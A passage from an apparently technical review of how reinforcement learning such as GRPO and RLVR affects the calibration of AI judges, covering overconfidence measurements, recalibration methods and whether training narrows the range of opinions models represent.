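Without the division by the standard deviations, the formula is proportional to the true advantage. When the forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the division does little harm because σ_A and σ_B are similar. As the forecasts gather above 50%, σ_B grows larger than σ_A, which reduces the weight of the penalty for overconfidence. The forecasts then move higher, which widens the gap between σ_A and σ_B and reduces the penalty's weight further. Below 50%, the same process pushes forecasts towards zero.

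The researchers tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, with a random probability of "yes" for each category. A minimal model chose a forecast from 1% to 99% and received a log score based on one yes-or-no outcome per question. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 1% or 99% for every category, with a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

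They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict biological experiments. Given a gene and a set of related genes that describe a cell's state, the model had to state the probability that reducing the first gene's activity would strongly affect that state. On genes it hadn't seen in training, the calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Two other training algorithms that omit this division reached 0.040 and 0.038.

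Accuracy was nearly the same for every method, so it did not reveal overconfidence. In the artificial test, each method's forecasts fell on the same side of 50% as the actual answer about 75% of the time. In the biological test, this figure ranged from 67% to 68%. A developer who tracks only agreement with the labels could train a judge to state 99% on a closely divided pair and see no change in that agreement.

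Both experiments used the log score. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found a similar bias, but they didn't train a model with that score. Neither experiment involved preferences, but the mechanism needs only an outcome that varies between similar prompts, as individual votes on a contested pair do. Majority labels from a large panel vary much less, so the division would do less damage to forecasts of the majority's choice.

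Damani and colleagues had already removed the division from their version of GRPO because they thought doing so might help with extreme miscalibration. Their results therefore reflect changes to both the reward and the optimizer. A developer who copies only the reward formula into standard GRPO may get worse calibration than they reported.

### When every sampled verdict is the same

Under GRPO with a 0/1 reward, a judge learns nothing from a group in which every output fails, and the same is true of any group in which all the verdicts agree. If the judge answers "A" with probability q, a group of G independent samples is unanimous with probability

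q^G + (1 − q)^G.

If a judge answers "A" with probability q = 0.95, all eight answers in a group will be "A" about 66% of the time. Unanimous groups give no signal even when the stored label is "B", so training has few chances to correct an overconfident judge.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, met this problem while training an AI judge for Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts favored the same response. Their judge outputs a helpfulness score for each response and a graded ranking of the pair, and its reward has several parts:

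| Part of the judge's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking favors the labeled response | +4 |
| Ranking and helpfulness scores differ from the target values | A penalty that grows with the distance |
| Ranking contradicts the judge's own helpfulness scores | −0.5 |
| Program can't read the verdict | −8 |

The distance penalty lets training continue when all the verdicts agree, because one sample may rank A as slightly better and another as much better. These differences can be tiny, and dividing by the standard deviation would inflate them into full-sized updates. Raj and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but don't divide. In a related training run, they kept the division and set a minimum of 0.05 for the divisor, which limits the inflation.

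An adjustment that discourages the judge from using some grades too often brought its verdicts closer to the overall pattern of the labels. The share of verdicts that would have to move to another grade to match that pattern fell from about 33% to 8%, with no loss of accuracy. During training, the distance from the target values kept improving more than accuracy did, and a plain 0/1 reward would not have reflected most of that improvement.

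The distance penalty that Raj and colleagues call "calibration" measures how closely the judge matches grades that Google's Gemini Flash model gave each pair on a seven-point scale. This is different from the calibration of a probability. A judge that matches the grades has learned how strongly Gemini Flash prefers a response, which may have little to do with how many people prefer it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

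### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Removing the division still leaves a reward that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, trained models on mathematics using a 0/1 reward and GRPO without the division. Accuracy improved during training, but the models became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

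Wang and colleagues measured confidence by the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer, without asking it to state a number. They then compared right and wrong answers to the same question using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the right answer has the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

GRPO raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, but the size of the push depends only on the rewards. A right answer that already has much higher confidence than the wrong ones gets the same push as one that ranks below them. The researchers prove that this objective can improve without improving the AUC. In practice, they found that the model became more confident in both right and wrong answers, probably because it overfitted the easy questions.

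Their alternative, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization, compares each right answer with each wrong one in the group. The push for a pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(g/τ)),

where g is the right answer's confidence minus the wrong answer's, and τ controls how quickly the push fades. Pairs in the wrong order get the largest push, and pairs that are already far apart get almost none. The method also skips right answers that the starting model finds very improbable, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that it finds very probable, since they may contain only a small slip.

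On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the AUC rose from 0.63 under GRPO to 0.78 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.54 to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was similar or better. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could score a perfect 1 by stating 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one. These results therefore can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

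The method would also need a different purpose to suit preferences that divide raters. If the stored label is "A", training would make the judge assign a higher probability to its arguments for A than to its arguments for B. That helps with a mathematics problem, where the argument for the wrong answer contains an error. On a 5–3 vote for A, it would make the judge assign a lower probability to reasons that three of the eight raters may have had for choosing B.

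### A proper score on preference pairs

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a proper score on preferences. They trained two judges, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, to state the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer response B. The training set had 50,000 prompts, each with two responses and a single vote between them. Training used GRPO with either a Brier or a log reward, and an output without a readable probability got the lowest possible reward.

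Li and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible judge, the best policy under the Brier reward outputs the population's true vote share for almost every pair. The same holds for the log reward, except that their version cuts off probabilities very close to 0 and 1. One vote per pair is enough, which confirms that single votes preserve the population's split on average.

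The researchers measured how close the judges' stated probabilities came to the split of ten votes on each of 1,000 new pairs. The table compares the judges before training, when they reasoned and then stated a confidence, and after training with the Brier reward.

| Measure | 9-billion judge, before | 9-billion judge, after | 7-billion judge, before | 7-billion judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
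| Mean squared error against the vote share | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.157 | 0.089 |
| ECE | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.169 | 0.102 |
| Agreement with the majority | 78.9% | 87.1% | 72.4% | 85.8% |

Training brought the forecasts closer to the votes, but the judges remained far from the optimum in the proof. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Random error from sampling only ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error. The larger judge's calibration error didn't improve, so its gain probably came mostly from picking the more popular response more often.

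For the larger judge, temperature scaling came close to reinforcement learning with much less compute. It leaves the judge unchanged and uses one number, chosen on separate data, to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. Its mean squared error was 0.084, and its calibration error was 0.083, slightly better than with reinforcement learning. For the smaller judge, reinforcement learning was clearly better on both measures.

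The Brier reward did better than the log reward on every measure for both judges. The bias from GRPO's division by the standard deviation might explain some of the remaining error, but the main comparison doesn't vary the optimizer, so it can't separate that bias from other causes.

The votes were also simulated. Few existing datasets have enough raters per pair to measure a split, so Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a response while playing a randomly selected persona. Personas played by one model may disagree less than real readers, or about different things. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn something about a spread of votes from single labels, but not that it can learn how people's votes split. A developer could train the same kind of judge on the single human votes in many existing preference datasets, but would need several votes on each test pair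 to check its probabilities.

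## How overconfident AI judges are

A 0/1 reward does nothing to keep a judge's stated confidence accurate. To find out how inaccurate the judges in use are, researchers have to choose a way to measure a judge's confidence and a set of labels to compare it with, and both choices can change the result a great deal.

### Reading a judge's confidence

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare three methods. The simplest is to ask the judge for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. Another is to ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the judge gives its most common verdict. The third method uses token probabilities. Before a language model writes its verdict, it computes a score for each possible next word, and the scores for "A" and "B" give

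p(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

A judge's stated confidence, its agreement across repeated samples, and its token probability can differ for the same pair. A judge might report 85% confidence in A, choose A in all ten samples, and give the letter "A" a probability of 97%. Repeated samples measure consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the token probability mostly reflects how firmly the letter follows from that reasoning, which already favors A.

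### What calibration error measures

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort verdicts into confidence bands, usually ten. In each band they take the gap between average confidence and the share of verdicts that match the labels, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bands:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Share that match the labels | Gap |
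|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 75% | 20 points |
| 65% | 40 | 65% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points, which some papers write as 12 and others as 0.12.

A judge's confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. If a judge matches the labels on 70% of pairs and states 70% every time, its ECE is 0, but a developer can't use its confidence to decide which verdicts to check. A second judge that states 90% on half the pairs and 50% on the rest, and matches the labels at those rates, also has an ECE of 0. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, separates the two, with an average penalty of 0.21 for the first judge and 0.17 for the second. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but base their conclusions on proper scoring rules.

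An overconfident judge can also look well calibrated on an easy test, because high confidence is justified when nearly all its answers are correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) measured the stated confidence of the smaller J1 judge on two benchmarks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 on RewardBench, where judges are usually right, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench.

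### Confidence about correct answers

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in points, for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probabilities |
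|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 12 | 13 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16 | 18 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| Llama distilled from R1 | 59.7% | 31 | 15 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39 | 47 | 45 |

Every pair has a correct answer, so these figures measure overconfidence about correctness and can't show whether a judge is overconfident about which of two wedding toasts people will prefer.

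The three models with the lowest ECE for stated confidence are all reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through RLVR, starting from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, and its calibration error is a third of V3's. This is evidence against the simple claim that RLVR makes a model overconfident.

A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every band. On that assumption, average stated confidence was about 89% for R1, 86% for V3 and 89% for GPT-4o. These averages are similar, so R1 was better calibrated mainly because it was right more often, and its better calibration isn't evidence that training made it less confident. R1's confidence did carry some information, since its Brier penalty was 0.13, compared with 0.18 for an equally accurate judge that always states 77%.

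The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact figures. Some models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, with Mistral-Nemo at 20%, and the paper doesn't explain why. It may have used a stricter definition of a correct verdict, which would raise every ECE. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-4.1 on 350 JudgeBench pairs and measured 71.7% accuracy, about nine points higher than the first paper did.

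### The judges of 2026

Li, Miao and colleagues compared 17 judges, most of which gave a verdict and a probability for each option without an explanation. Among them, GPT-6 Astra was right on 93.1% of the JudgeBench pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 87.4%. Gemini stated at least 90% confidence in 68% of its errors (about 30), compared with 25% (about 6) for GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Astra stated at least that much confidence, only 2.0% of its verdicts were wrong, so its high confidence was largely justified.

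The same study found severe overconfidence when judges had no reference text. The judges assessed 200 general responses, half of which people had labeled as containing invented facts and half as free of them. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56.0% of the labels and was 96% confident on average. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with 54.0% at 94% confidence, and JEV, a cheap commercial judge that outputs only probabilities, agreed with 53.5% at 91%. JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. The study didn't test GPT-6 on this task, and the labels again concern facts rather than taste.

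Some apparent overconfidence comes from bad labels. GPT-6's judgments differed from the supplied labels on 32 of 240 answers from another factual benchmark. After a person checked the disputed items against the evidence, only 4 of the 32 still counted as GPT-6's errors. A label that records which poem someone liked can't be corrected by checking it against evidence in this way.

Not all recent models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Five had worse Brier scores than a model would get by guessing and always stating 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question. GPT-5 was better calibrated with more reasoning effort, though its highest setting was no better than its standard one. The questions had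 known answers and didn't involve judging, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how confident models are when they judge preferences.

### Confidence about human preferences

Radharapu and colleagues made the most direct measurement on subjective pairs. They compared three J1 judges with the same models before reinforcement learning, using the 10,200 Chatbot Arena votes on which Whitehouse and colleagues had tested J1. The table gives each judge's ECE against the votes.

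| Judge | Stated number, before | Stated number, after | Ten samples, before | Ten samples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.310 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.223 | 0.197 |

Every judge was miscalibrated before training. Training on right-or-wrong verdicts hardly changed the confidence the judges stated, but it roughly doubled the smallest judge's calibration error when confidence was measured by how often repeated samples gave the same verdict. If that judge was overconfident in every confidence band, the accuracies in *J1* imply that the share of samples giving its usual verdict rose from about 71% to about 91%. A 0/1 reward should push a judge towards this kind of unanimity, but the larger judges didn't follow the pattern, so the effect isn't inevitable.

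After training, the largest judge's stated confidence was better calibrated on pairs with a correct answer (ECE fell from 0.131 to 0.074) but not on the human votes (ECE stayed at 0.12). Its accuracy also improved only on the pairs with a correct answer. J1's training labels didn't come from human votes, so we can't tell from these results what training on contested preference labels would do.

A more basic problem is that judges that score one response at a time often give the same response different scores. Girrbach and colleagues asked 12 judges to score the same responses ten times each. The most consistent judges gave a response their most common score for it only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%. A single score of 8 may therefore be partly luck. The researchers suggest averaging the points on the scale, weighted by their token probabilities, which gives the same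 result on every run. Asking whether a response was good and using the probability of "yes" worked less well for grading, because most of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1. These tests excluded ties and didn't compare scores with how people's votes split.

### When people are unsure or divided

A judge could be overconfident on average and still be less confident where people disagree. Few studies have tested this with several human judgments per item. *Judging with Confidence* uses simulated votes to compare ways of measuring a judge's confidence. Before training, both judges were best calibrated when they reasoned and then stated a number. For the 9-billion-parameter judge, this method gave an expected calibration error of 0.087, compared with 0.118 for stating a number without reasoning, 0.129 for token probabilities and 0.140 for ten samples.

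*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares a judge's confidence with that of human annotators. Both decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The judge gave the top rating to most items. On those items, it agreed with annotators 95–97% of the time when they were confident, but only about two thirds of the time when they were least confident. The judge therefore gave its top rating both to clear cases and to cases that people found hard. It rarely gave a rating of 2 or 3, but those ratings were informative, because agreement on those items was no better than chance.

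An AI judge's verdicts can follow human opinion more closely than its confidence does. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed with each other 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive, while an AI judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. The judge was also more likely to choose an argument when more people preferred it, with a correlation of 0.49. But the 56% measures agreement with another person and the 72% measures agreement with a majority, so they aren't directly comparable. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of arguments, one person would match the more popular side about 67% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that such mismatched comparisons often make judges seem to equal or surpass people. With matched comparisons, people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks.

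The usual pattern of overconfidence can reverse when a judge has the option to express doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions on which human annotators often split. For most models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was that the model gave this answer and the person picked a side. The models were also uncertain about the same aspects of legal reasoning as people were. A judge restricted to "A" or "B" may therefore seem more decisive than it would with a third option.

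The result also depends on whose judgments the labels record. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowd workers. The correlations were 0.43–0.61 with the experts and 0.03–0.07 with the crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. A judge could be well calibrated for one group and badly calibrated for the other on the same texts, so an ECE for matters of taste means little unless the researchers name the group.

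Disagreement among judges also limits how accurate they can be. Cao and colleagues found that 21 judges agreed on 74.0% of all pairs but only 49.8% of the most contested ones, which made up 23% of the data. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a pair, only one can match the label. If both state 90% confidence, their average confidence is 40 points above their 50% accuracy, whatever the label is. A developer can check for this overconfidence without collecting human votes.

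### Probes

Radharapu and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence with a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it finishes a judgment. They used the Brier penalty to train the probe to predict whether the verdict matched the label, and left the judge unchanged. On Chatbot Arena votes, the ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 for the six judges in the earlier comparison. The probe was clearly better than both other methods for every judge except the two Qwen models, for which ten samples did about as well but took ten times the computation.

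The probes did more to correct the judges' overall level of confidence than to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe for the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama judge cut the ECE from 0.145 to 0.077, mostly by lowering the judge's confidence towards its average accuracy. The probability that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the easier RewardBench, the probes' confidence estimates were too low, and most judges' stated confidence was better calibrated.

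A probe also needs labeled verdicts to learn from and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell judges through an online service rarely give. It may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

### Averaging over response order

Swapping the order of the two responses reveals some errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* examined pairs of search results for which a judge's preference reversed when the order was swapped. In about 75% of these cases, the judge's confidence was above 95% both times. Suppose it gives A a 96% chance of being better when A comes first and a 4% chance when A comes second. The average is 50%, which is a much more sensible estimate when the preference depends on the order.

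Averaging over both orders corrects for a bias towards the first position because that bias helps A in one order and B in the other. It doesn't remove a preference for long or elaborate answers, which favors the same response in both orders. After averaging, JEV's error rate at 90% confidence or more was 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate.

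*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as calibration errors within groups of pairs. For example, when a judge is 80% confident, it might be right 70% of the time when it picks the longer response and 90% when it picks the shorter one. The judge looks perfectly calibrated overall, and no single replacement for the 80% would be right for both groups. The method adjusts confidence for many groups at once, including some that nobody has named, if the pattern of errors can be detected from the information it has about the pair. It needs labeled human preferences and defines bias as a departure from them, so if the raters favor long answers, the corrected judge will too.

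### Combining several judges

Combining several judges can improve calibration. Tian and colleagues gave their models' verdicts and explanations to one more model, which made the final decision. With Qwen3-235B in that role, accuracy rose to 86.3% and the ECE fell to 6, compared with 80.0% and 11 for a simple majority vote. But the result depended heavily on the final model. With DeepSeek-R1, the ECE rose from 12 to 21, and with GPT-4o it was 44.

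Errors that judges share limit how much combining them can help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), on all seven datasets of graded ratings, judges agreed with each other more than with the labels. When judges make the same mistakes, their agreement raises confidence but provides little additional evidence that they are right.

### Recalibration for a new task

The simplest correction is to adjust the judge's probabilities with a short formula fitted to labeled examples. Temperature scaling does this with one number, and Platt scaling adds a second that shifts all the probabilities up or down. Neither changes which verdict the judge is most confident about, and an adjustment that suits one task may be wrong for another.

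Li, Miao and colleagues found that JEV's probabilities were not extreme enough on RewardBench and too extreme on JudgeBench and a factual benchmark. They fitted a separate temperature for each benchmark, using a small sample. On new items from the same benchmarks, this lowered the log penalty from 0.496 to 0.304 on the factual one but raised it slightly on the other two.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested the problem more broadly, with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summaries. They fitted an adjustment on one task and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations. Platt scaling fitted on the original task did harm in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Each test had only 24 items, so the averages are more informative than any single transfer.

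A developer can't reliably predict a failure from the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two tasks. That difference had a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcome, and 0.09 when a second model wrote the responses. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabeled examples alone, because two tasks can have the same inputs and judge scores but different right answers.

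All eight tasks had rules that defined a correct answer, but the proof applies equally to matters of taste. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge of summaries on experts' ratings and then uses it to predict crowd workers' ratings. The summaries and the judge's scores stay the same, and only the labels change. The developer can't detect this change from the text, so they need new ratings from the group the judge is supposed to represent.

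### A calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a judge stays calibrated while another model trains against it. The judge, built by their employer, FuturixAI, is a 26-billion-parameter model that outputs a probability for each answer to a fixed question, in this case whether a solution to a math problem had the correct final answer. They averaged its probabilities over different orders of the options and fitted Platt scaling once, on 1,024 labeled solutions by other models. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the judge's probability as the reward. For comparison, they used the token probabilities of the ordinary language model from which FuturixAI had built the judge, with the same corrections.

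Across 25,600 solutions written during training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the token probabilities. Both were too cautious on average. The judge's mean reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout training, so the model being trained didn't learn to exploit it.

Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better model. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the company's judge and to 75.5% with the token probabilities, and the gap between the two could be due to chance. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%. One reason may be that GRPO uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, which stay the same if a judge scores every solution ten points too high. A judge has to rank the answers to one prompt correctly, which ECE doesn't measure.

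The judge became overconfident on hard problems. In a separate run on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave solutions an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11. The researchers had fitted the correction on problems of mixed difficulty, and it didn't carry over to these harder ones. In a test on programming tasks, only 74% of the solutions that the judge scored above 90% before any correction were right, possibly because it read the code without running it.

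All these tasks had known answers, so Agnihotri and Kapoor could check the judge's probability for every solution during training. A developer who used the same method to train a model to write poems would have no answer key, and would have to keep collecting votes on the new poems to learn whether the judge was still calibrated.

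## Whether training against a checker narrows value judgments

Suppose 60% of people would advise the daughter in the earlier example to move her father into a care home, and 40% would keep him at home with support. A model answering such questions could lose the minority view in two ways. It might wrongly predict that nearly everyone favors the move, or it might predict the split correctly and still recommend the move to everyone who asks. Papers on "diversity" often treat these as the same problem, but they require different evidence, because a model can describe a disagreement accurately without ever recommending the less popular option.

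### Predicting how people disagree

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how annotators disagree. It used five datasets with several human labels per item. In one, annotators judged whether a social media post is hate speech, and in three, whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of chatbot responses. The models read the annotation guidelines and predicted what share of annotators would say yes.

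At each of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, the researchers compared an RLVR model with an RLHF model built on the same or a similar base. The RLHF model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. They tested every model with and without five worked examples in its prompt, for a total of 50 comparisons across the datasets.

Let p be the share of annotators who said yes and p̂ the model's prediction. Ni and colleagues used two measures:

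variance correlation = the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂)

distributional alignment = the average of |p − p̂|, where lower is better.

The variance p(1 − p) is zero when annotators agree and largest when they split evenly, so the correlation shows whether a model can tell contested items from clear ones. It doesn't show whether the model predicts which answer most annotators chose. If 20% of annotators said yes and the model predicts 80%, the variance is exactly right but the predicted share is off by 60 points, an error that the other measure detects.

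The researchers applied both measures to 1,000 random items from each dataset, and only the second to 200 contested items per dataset, on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. On the contested items, RLVR models came closer to the human share than their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, but reasoning step by step improved the RLHF models' predictions in 70%. Forcing the RLVR models to think longer rarely made a significant difference.

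Averaging the published results over the five datasets gives these errors on contested items, in percentage points:

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, answering directly | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| RLHF, reasoning step by step | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| RLVR | 24.6 | 26.4 |

On every dataset, with or without examples, the RLVR models did worse than the RLHF models that also reasoned. But without examples, they did better on four of the five datasets than the RLHF models that answered directly.

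All of these errors are large. On contested items the true share lies between one third and two thirds, so a program that always predicted 50% would miss by at most 16.7 points, less than every average error in the table. The contested set therefore mostly penalizes extreme predictions. On the random items, where people agree more often, the RLVR models came closer to the human share in 62% of comparisons. Both results make sense if RLVR models predict more lopsided splits.

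Accuracy on contested pairs is weak evidence that a model can detect disagreement. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on human votes, and its predicted vote share on contested HelpSteer2 pairs was off by only 9.4 points, a smaller error than that of any large model. But on random pairs, the correlation between its predicted variance and the real variance was 0.003. The model probably predicted a nearly even split for most pairs.

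Variance correlation is the better test of whether a model can identify where people disagree. On that measure, the RLVR models won 40% of the comparisons, which is not a significant difference. No large model did well on preferences. Without examples, the average correlation on HelpSteer2 was 0.14 for RLHF models that answered directly, 0.18 for those that reasoned and 0.14 for RLVR models. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models are also poor at recognizing pairs that divide raters.

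Ni and colleagues also read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, an RLVR model, and DeepSeek-V3, its RLHF counterpart, made very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 relied mainly on the written guidelines and treated all annotators as applying them the same way, while V3 accounted for annotators' different backgrounds. For example, if a post contained no slur or profanity, R1 tended to predict that nobody would call it hate speech. Training on problems with one right answer could produce this tendency, but 40 items chosen because the models' predictions differed so much can't establish the cause.

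### Whether RLVR caused the difference

Of the five "RLVR" models, only DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning with a checker. The other four are distillations, existing Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, so they may have copied R1's tendencies.

The comparison at the smallest size is also flawed because its "RLHF" model comes from the Tulu 3 family, whose training recipe includes a stage of RLVR. The pair with 671 billion parameters comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward, but those two models differ in other ways too.

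RLVR had mainly covered mathematics and code, so no checker had rewarded the models for matching a stored preference label. Training on majority labels for contested questions could do more harm, because the reward would treat minority answers as wrong, or less, because the model would at least practice on such questions. The experiment has no condition that would distinguish these possibilities.

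Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yoon and colleagues, which found that reasoning models state their confidence in their own answers more accurately. Both groups' findings can be true, because a model can be justifiably confident about which label most annotators chose and still misjudge how many disagreed.

### Tests on newer models

The closest tests on newer models vary whether a model reasons before it answers, not how its developers trained it. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI, a set of language questions with 100 human answers each, typically about whether one sentence follows from another. It compared the spread of human answers with the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers before and after reasoning.

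Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of human opinion in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations, usually by a small amount. The researchers then pasted one model's reasoning into another. The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% to 22% of the variation in distance from human opinion. The text determined which answer the model ranked highest, while the model reading it largely determined how much probability the other answers kept.

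This result weakens the idea that reasoning alone erases disagreement. It doesn't show whether RLVR erases disagreement, because every "before" measurement comes from a model already trained to reason.

Results from simulated surveys are less favorable. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that reasoning did not consistently bring two Qwen3 models' answers closer to those of real population groups, and sometimes moved them further away. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated consumers' purchases, reasoning narrowed the range of responses, apparently because it committed the model to one justification. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or diversity between direct and step-by-step answers, although the step-by-step answers clustered heavily on particular options.

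In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on and off. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for two models and in 6% to 9% for the other three. Agreement among the models was almost the same in both modes, at 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

On 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 once they reasoned. Madur notes that this apparent narrowing is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The choice of scenarios also favors it, because scenarios picked for disagreement will tend to show more agreement on any second run, while agreement could only fall on the 79 scenarios where the models had all agreed. The study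 has no human votes, so it can't show whether the models come closer to how people split with or without reasoning.

### Describing a split and reproducing it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They then asked for one choice in each of 200 separate calls, and it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

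Across five such tasks, the researchers measured the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match the target distribution. It was between 43% and 52% when the model made individual choices, whatever the wording of the prompt, and 3% when it described the distribution. But describing a distribution is easy when the prompt already contains the numbers. The more informative test used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, for which the model had to estimate public opinion itself. GPT-4o misplaced 46% of the probability when it answered as 100 different personas, and 22% when it described the whole distribution in one answer.

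Ni and colleagues also found that, in 98% of comparisons on contested items, asking a model what share of annotators would say yes gave a closer match to the actual share than counting ten sampled verdicts. So if a model gives the same verdict every time, a developer can't conclude that it is unaware of the other side.

Jang and colleagues also measured where in training the narrowing occurs, using OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. The table gives the share of probability that is misplaced when the model makes individual choices.

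| Stage of OLMo 2 | Probability in the wrong place |
|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 23.6% |
| After imitating example answers | 32.1% |
| After direct preference optimization | 41.1% |
| After RLVR | 44.2% |

RLVR accounts for 3.1 of the 20.6 points, or about 15% of the increase. That contribution may be due to chance, since repeating the test on other models with a new random seed shifted some averages by up to 4 points. The imitation and preference stages caused most of the increase. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers describe no RLHF stage, still rose from 20% to 45% after instruction training.

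In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behavior, instruction-tuned models matched human answers less well than models without instruction training on questions that divided people. The RLHF models Ni and colleagues used as a baseline had therefore probably narrowed already, and any effect of RLVR would be in addition to that. OLMo 2's RLVR stage used checkable tasks, so its results don't show how much narrowing a stage built on stored preferences would add.

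### Three kinds of pluralism

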